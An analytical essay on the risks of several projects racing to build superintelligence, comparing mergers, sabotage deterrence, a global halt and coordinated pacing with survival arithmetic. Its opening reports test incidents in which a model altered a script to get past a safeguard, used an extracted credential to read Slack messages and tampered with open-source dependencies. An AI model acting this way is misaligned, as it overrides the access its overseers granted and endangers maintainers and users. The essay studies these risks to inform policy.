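Today's security models aren't capable enough for using them to be a critical try, but trusting them is already a problem. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope, though it acknowledges that test results show less when a model is aware it is being tested. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation with 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged Astra for more serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times.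 In one case, Astra altered a script to get past a safeguard. In another, it extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages.

In a separate simulation by AISI, Astra tried to attack open-source maintainers by tampering with software that other programs depend on. A model with Astra's skills would be an obvious choice to help such maintainers find flaws in their software.

People don't have to trust an AI as much if they give it work they can check. A sound patch or air filter works whatever the motives of the AI that designed it. An AI that hunts other AIs across the internet must act too quickly for anyone to review its decisions. This is another reason to prefer Buterin's armor, provided that people can check the work fast enough, and they have already fallen behind on Mythos Preview's bug reports.

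## Proposals to limit how many projects make the attempt

If people can't count on containing a failure, they can try to reduce the number of attempts. In the example with no containment and a 90 percent chance of success for each developer, the chance of survival was 0.31 with a leader and ten other developers. With only two others, it would be 0.73.

Governments could merge projects, threaten to sabotage reckless ones, or ban all projects. A milder option is to agree on a pace, which leaves the same number of projects but gives each more time. Competitors can make even the leader less careful, a problem that the survival model has mostly left out and that all four proposals also address.

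### How competitors endanger the leader

One pessimistic writer argues that people could fail to align a superintelligence even if it were no harder than building a steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but nobody built a steam-powered vehicle until Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly crashed the vehicle into a wall. On this view, a comparable oversight in a superintelligence would kill everybody.

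Even if alignment is easy, it takes time, so a company that knew how to align its system might skip the work for fear that a competitor would finish first. A sufficiently careful company in the lead could avoid this, but the writer doesn't think any of the leading companies has credibly shown that it would. The writer roughly guesses that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction even if alignment is easy and today's methods carry over to superintelligence.

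On the one-attempt reading, only the leader's chance of success matters. Competitors lower that chance if fear of them makes the leader rush, even if they never make an attempt themselves. On the every-attempt reading, competitors can have the same effect and also make attempts of their own. The next table assumes that a lone project has a 10 percent chance of failing, and that each additional project raises every project's chance of failing by one percentage point.

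| Number of projects | Leader's chance of success | Survival if all must succeed, ignoring the rush | Survival if all must succeed, including the rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Governments may rush too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warn that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of an AI if the alternative were falling behind an enemy. They describe several powers taking this gamble as "global Russian roulette".

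Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the bomb project, said that a risk above three in a million would be too high. If AI developers kept to Compton's limit, even 1,000 attempts would have a combined risk of only about 0.3 percent. By contrast, three powers that each accepted a 10 percent risk would together run a 27 percent risk. Limiting the number of projects therefore matters most when the projects are reckless, but their owners are also least likely to agree to a limit then.

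The four proposals differ a good deal in whom they would cover.

| Proposal | Attempts it would leave | Who might escape it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge Western projects | One project in the West, plus everyone else's | China and other countries outside the merger | The race with China gets worse, or a small group uses the project to seize power |
| Threaten sabotage | None, while the threats work | Terrorists and anyone else whom threats don't deter | Spies miss a project, or sabotage leads to war |
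| Halt everyone | None, while the halt lasts | Secret projects | A secret project succeeds in building a superintelligence |
| Agree on a pace | All of them, but later or with more care | Companies and countries that don't sign | An outsider catches up, or the signatories break their word |

### Merging the Western projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines plans to combine the West's AGI efforts. It concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but that nobody should be very confident either way.

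The clearest benefit of a single project is less racing between Western companies. Forethought thinks this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could instead reduce racing by regulating several companies. Competition can also make companies safer, since they may publish safety research to appear responsible or look for faults in each other's systems.

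The effect on competition with China could go either way. Pooling the West's computers might increase its lead, and a larger lead would make it easier to slow down when the danger is greatest. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan. The merged Western project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it harder to justify a pause, however large the lead.

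For example, suppose six developers are close to building a dangerous system, and four of them are Western. Merging those four would leave three projects. If each project has a 90 percent chance of success and all must succeed, the merger raises the chance of survival from 53 to 73 percent. But if the merger worsens the race enough to lower each project's chance to 80 percent, the chance of survival is 51 percent, slightly lower than without the merger.

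Theft can also undo a merger, because anyone who steals a model's weights becomes another developer. A single project has fewer systems to protect and could get government help with security, but foreign spies would try harder to break into it. One reader of the note gave a made-up example in which thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a merged project, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three smaller ones because they have to divide their efforts. Their chance of stealing from at least one of the three is still 70 percent.

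### Whether one good project can save the rest

The same reader thinks Forethought missed the main argument for a merger. The reader compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned AIs, so more projects mean more draws. The reader thinks a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can repair, because people die easily and a hostile AI could extort the ones it doesn't kill. On this every-attempt reading, an aligned AI wouldn't help much if somebody else built a misaligned one three months later.

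One of the note's authors replied that one responsible laboratory might instead reduce the risk from the others. It could share a method for aligning AI, produce strong experimental evidence that ordinary training makes AIs seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. The reader guessed that these would have a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk if they happened. But sharing an alignment method would mean giving competitors a valuable secret, and the reader had seen AI companies do very little of that.

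The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a 40 percent chance of solving it. With five projects, everybody lives if the two successful ones can stop the other three, and everybody dies if they can't. If each failed project needs a separate effort to contain it, five projects are better than one only if each effort has at least a 74 percent chance of working, since all three must work and 0.74³ is about 0.4.

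Both sides partly agree about timing. The author thinks one good project can save the rest today and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. That would favor having several projects now and fewer later. But a late merger might be harder, because the companies would be richer and more powerful by then.

They also disagree about whether regulation would be a kind of merger. The reader says that a government that decides who may train which models, and when, has centralized development, whatever it calls this. The author calls development centralized only if a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, because only that would give one organization sole control of the technology. Under the author's definition, a government could impose strict rules without concentrating power as much.

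### What a lone project gives up

A merger also removes the competitors best able to stop a system that goes wrong. Suppose each project has a chance *q* of success, and a sound project has a chance *d* of stopping a failed one. With one project, the chance of survival is *q*. With two, people survive if both succeed, or if one fails and the other stops it:

survival with two projects = *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*d*

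This is larger than *q* whenever *d* is more than one half, however good or bad the projects are. So two equally competent, independent projects are safer than one if the sound project would probably win.

The next table uses *q* = 0.9. With six projects, at least one must be sound, and somebody has to stop each failure separately.

| Chance that sound projects stop a failed one | One project | Two projects | Six projects |
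|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Two projects do well here because the second can act as a check without adding many more chances to fail. One participant in the discussion, without doing the arithmetic, wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. The table makes larger numbers of projects look better than they are, because projects that share methods may fail together. It also leaves out racing. If a competitor raises each project's chance of failure from 10 to 11 percent, as in the earlier table, the sound project needs a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent.

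If only one project existed, the outcome would come close to depending on a single attempt, although that project would still have to succeed every time it built a stronger system.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project, closely tied to the US government, might let a few people seize permanent control. The survival model doesn't include this risk. They could make the AI secretly loyal to themselves, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover it. The rest of the world would also have less access to advanced AI, since the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors.

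Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and laws could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such limits once it became powerful enough. Such a project would find it harder to eliminate a competitor than to ignore a rule, which is a good reason to want at least two projects even if having only one would make accidents slightly less likely.

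### Threatening to sabotage reckless projects

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a merger of projects aimed at world dominance. A desert compound where a government had gathered its chips and researchers would be easy to spot by satellite, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect China to wait for the result without responding. The project would threaten China's survival if it lost control of its AI, and it would still threaten China if it kept control.

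*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect others to disable its project before it finishes. The paper models the idea on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim would strike back.

The project that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion," in which AIs carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think developers using today's safeguards would probably lose control, and they warn that there may be only one chance to get it right.

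A rival could start with espionage and then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect itself. Burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still bribe an employee.

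As long as deterrence works, nobody makes a critical try, including states that would have succeeded. If rivals disable only nine bids in ten, ten bids would still produce one critical try on average. Terrorists and small rogue states may not respond to threats, so the paper proposes denying them chips and model weights. Chips could, for example, report their location and shut down if smuggled abroad.

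Hendrycks and colleagues say states must work deliberately to maintain the arrangement. Each state should know what its rivals would do at each stage, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. States should build data centers far from cities and allow inspections so that a rival doesn't bomb one that only runs a chatbot. They suggest using AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets, but call this idea speculative.

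The paper dismisses a moratorium partly because states can't verify that others are obeying it, but states that rely on sabotage also need to know what their rivals are building. The paper argues that spying is easy because an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies. Spying may become harder as AI helps companies find and fix such flaws.

Sabotage could also make an accident more likely. If spies corrupt a model's training and the developer doesn't notice, it may run a less reliable system than it would have built without the sabotage. The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its project or finish it quickly, which deterrence is supposed to prevent. MAIM is most convincing while dangerous AI requires enormous, visible data centers, and even its proposers don't expect the standoff to last decades.

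### Halting everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares want a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website for their book, they advise governments not to negotiate the halt with AI companies. They say any plan that requires Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to agree is probably the wrong plan. They add that closing OpenAI wouldn't save the world, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or somebody else would destroy it instead.

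The proposal for a halt assumes the most pessimistic version of the view that every developer must succeed on the first try, so the halt would have to cover everyone. Governments would therefore need people who understand chips, data centers and how to monitor foreign countries.

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* is a forum post about the book's proposal by someone who puts the chance of disaster between 10 and 90 percent. The writer worries that a ban might let an underground laboratory win, that companies might race harder while the ban was still being discussed, and that limits on publishing AI research could also hold back safety research.

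A defender of the ban answered that once governments controlled the necessary resources, secret projects would have more trouble getting them, so there would be fewer such projects. The defender conceded that a badly designed ban could still improve a secret project's chance of winning. A looming ban might bring some reckless attempts forward, but they would involve weaker and less dangerous systems than later attempts. Safety researchers could keep working in secret where necessary, as many military scientists do now.

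Much of this disagreement depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. If it takes huge data centers, governments can watch for them. The post's writer thinks building it will be fairly easy, and that small groups seem harmless now only because the large companies are moving so fast. If so, a ban might stop everyone except those most willing to break it. Another commenter suggested a single international project to do all the permitted research, so that the halt would merge the world's projects into one.

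In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one reader objected that a ban is itself a one-shot problem, because governments would have to design it well enough to last without knowing how long it would be needed. The reader feared that North Korean hackers could use a popular online game to link players' graphics cards around the world, or that Russian researchers could find a way to do without such chips in five or ten years. The responsible companies, having stopped, might then be unable to catch up. The reader would rather trust a moderately responsible company such as Anthropic, while admitting that the risk of failure would be higher.

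This is a serious objection, but it makes the ban sound more fragile than it is. A breach is final only if the secret project builds a superintelligence before anyone stops it. If inspectors find an illegal data center early, they can close it and improve the rules. But the inspectors still face the every-attempt problem, because they must stop every project that comes close to finishing. If somebody had a 2 percent chance of evading them each year, the ban would have an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty.

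Whether a ten-year ban would help depends on what people did during it. Suppose the leader and ten others went ahead after the ban, and safety research had raised each project's chance of success from 90 to 99 percent. Suppose also that if a project broke the ban, it alone would determine whether everyone survived, and would have a 50 percent chance of success. With no containment, the overall chance of survival would be 82 percent. If researchers had learned nothing during the ban, the chance would be about 35 percent, only slightly better than the 31 percent without a ban.

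Enforcing a limit also carries political risks. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a worldwide moratorium would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. A treaty might not require one, since existing states could inspect each other. But inspectors able to find every hidden computer would have a lot of power over ordinary people, and they would need even more if dangerous AI came to require less hardware.

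### Agreeing on a pace

Coordinated pacing requires less of governments. Everyone slows down or takes the same precautions, and nobody has to give up building AI. It also addresses the leader's fear of being overtaken. A company four months ahead of its nearest competitor can spend up to four months on extra safety work before it loses the lead, but if everyone waits a year, it can spend the whole year on that work and stay ahead.

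The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. Forethought thinks a slowdown would be particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI could help with safety research but might already be dangerous. A year's delay that ended before AI reached human level would be much less useful.

The incidents of 2026 led several companies to pause some of their work, but each did so alone. On 29 September, six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

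Under the one-page accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems unintentionally. A team inside the company and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and a committee of the company's board should oversee everything. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

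None of these measures limits how many companies may make an attempt, or how soon. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is therefore an attempt to raise *q*, each company's chance of success, and does little to reduce the fear of falling behind. A company that found a serious fault would still have to decide alone whether to stop while the others continued.

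The accord also leaves the companies to work out how to test their safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Using separate auditors has one advantage, since the Irregular incidents showed how a shared contractor can cause several companies to fail together. But if those auditors use different tests, a company may have trouble telling whether its competitors are being careful, which it needs to know before it can safely slow down.

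Suppose the accord worked extremely well and raised the five AI developers among its signatories from a 90 to a 99 percent chance of success. If six other developers stayed at 90 percent, and nobody could contain a failure, the chance that all eleven succeeded would rise from 31 to about 51 percent. Most of the remaining risk would come from the six that hadn't signed. The signatories have agreed to keep meeting to develop common standards, which governments could later write into law. A US law could cover American companies that stayed out of the accord, but covering developers in other countries would require an agreement between governments.
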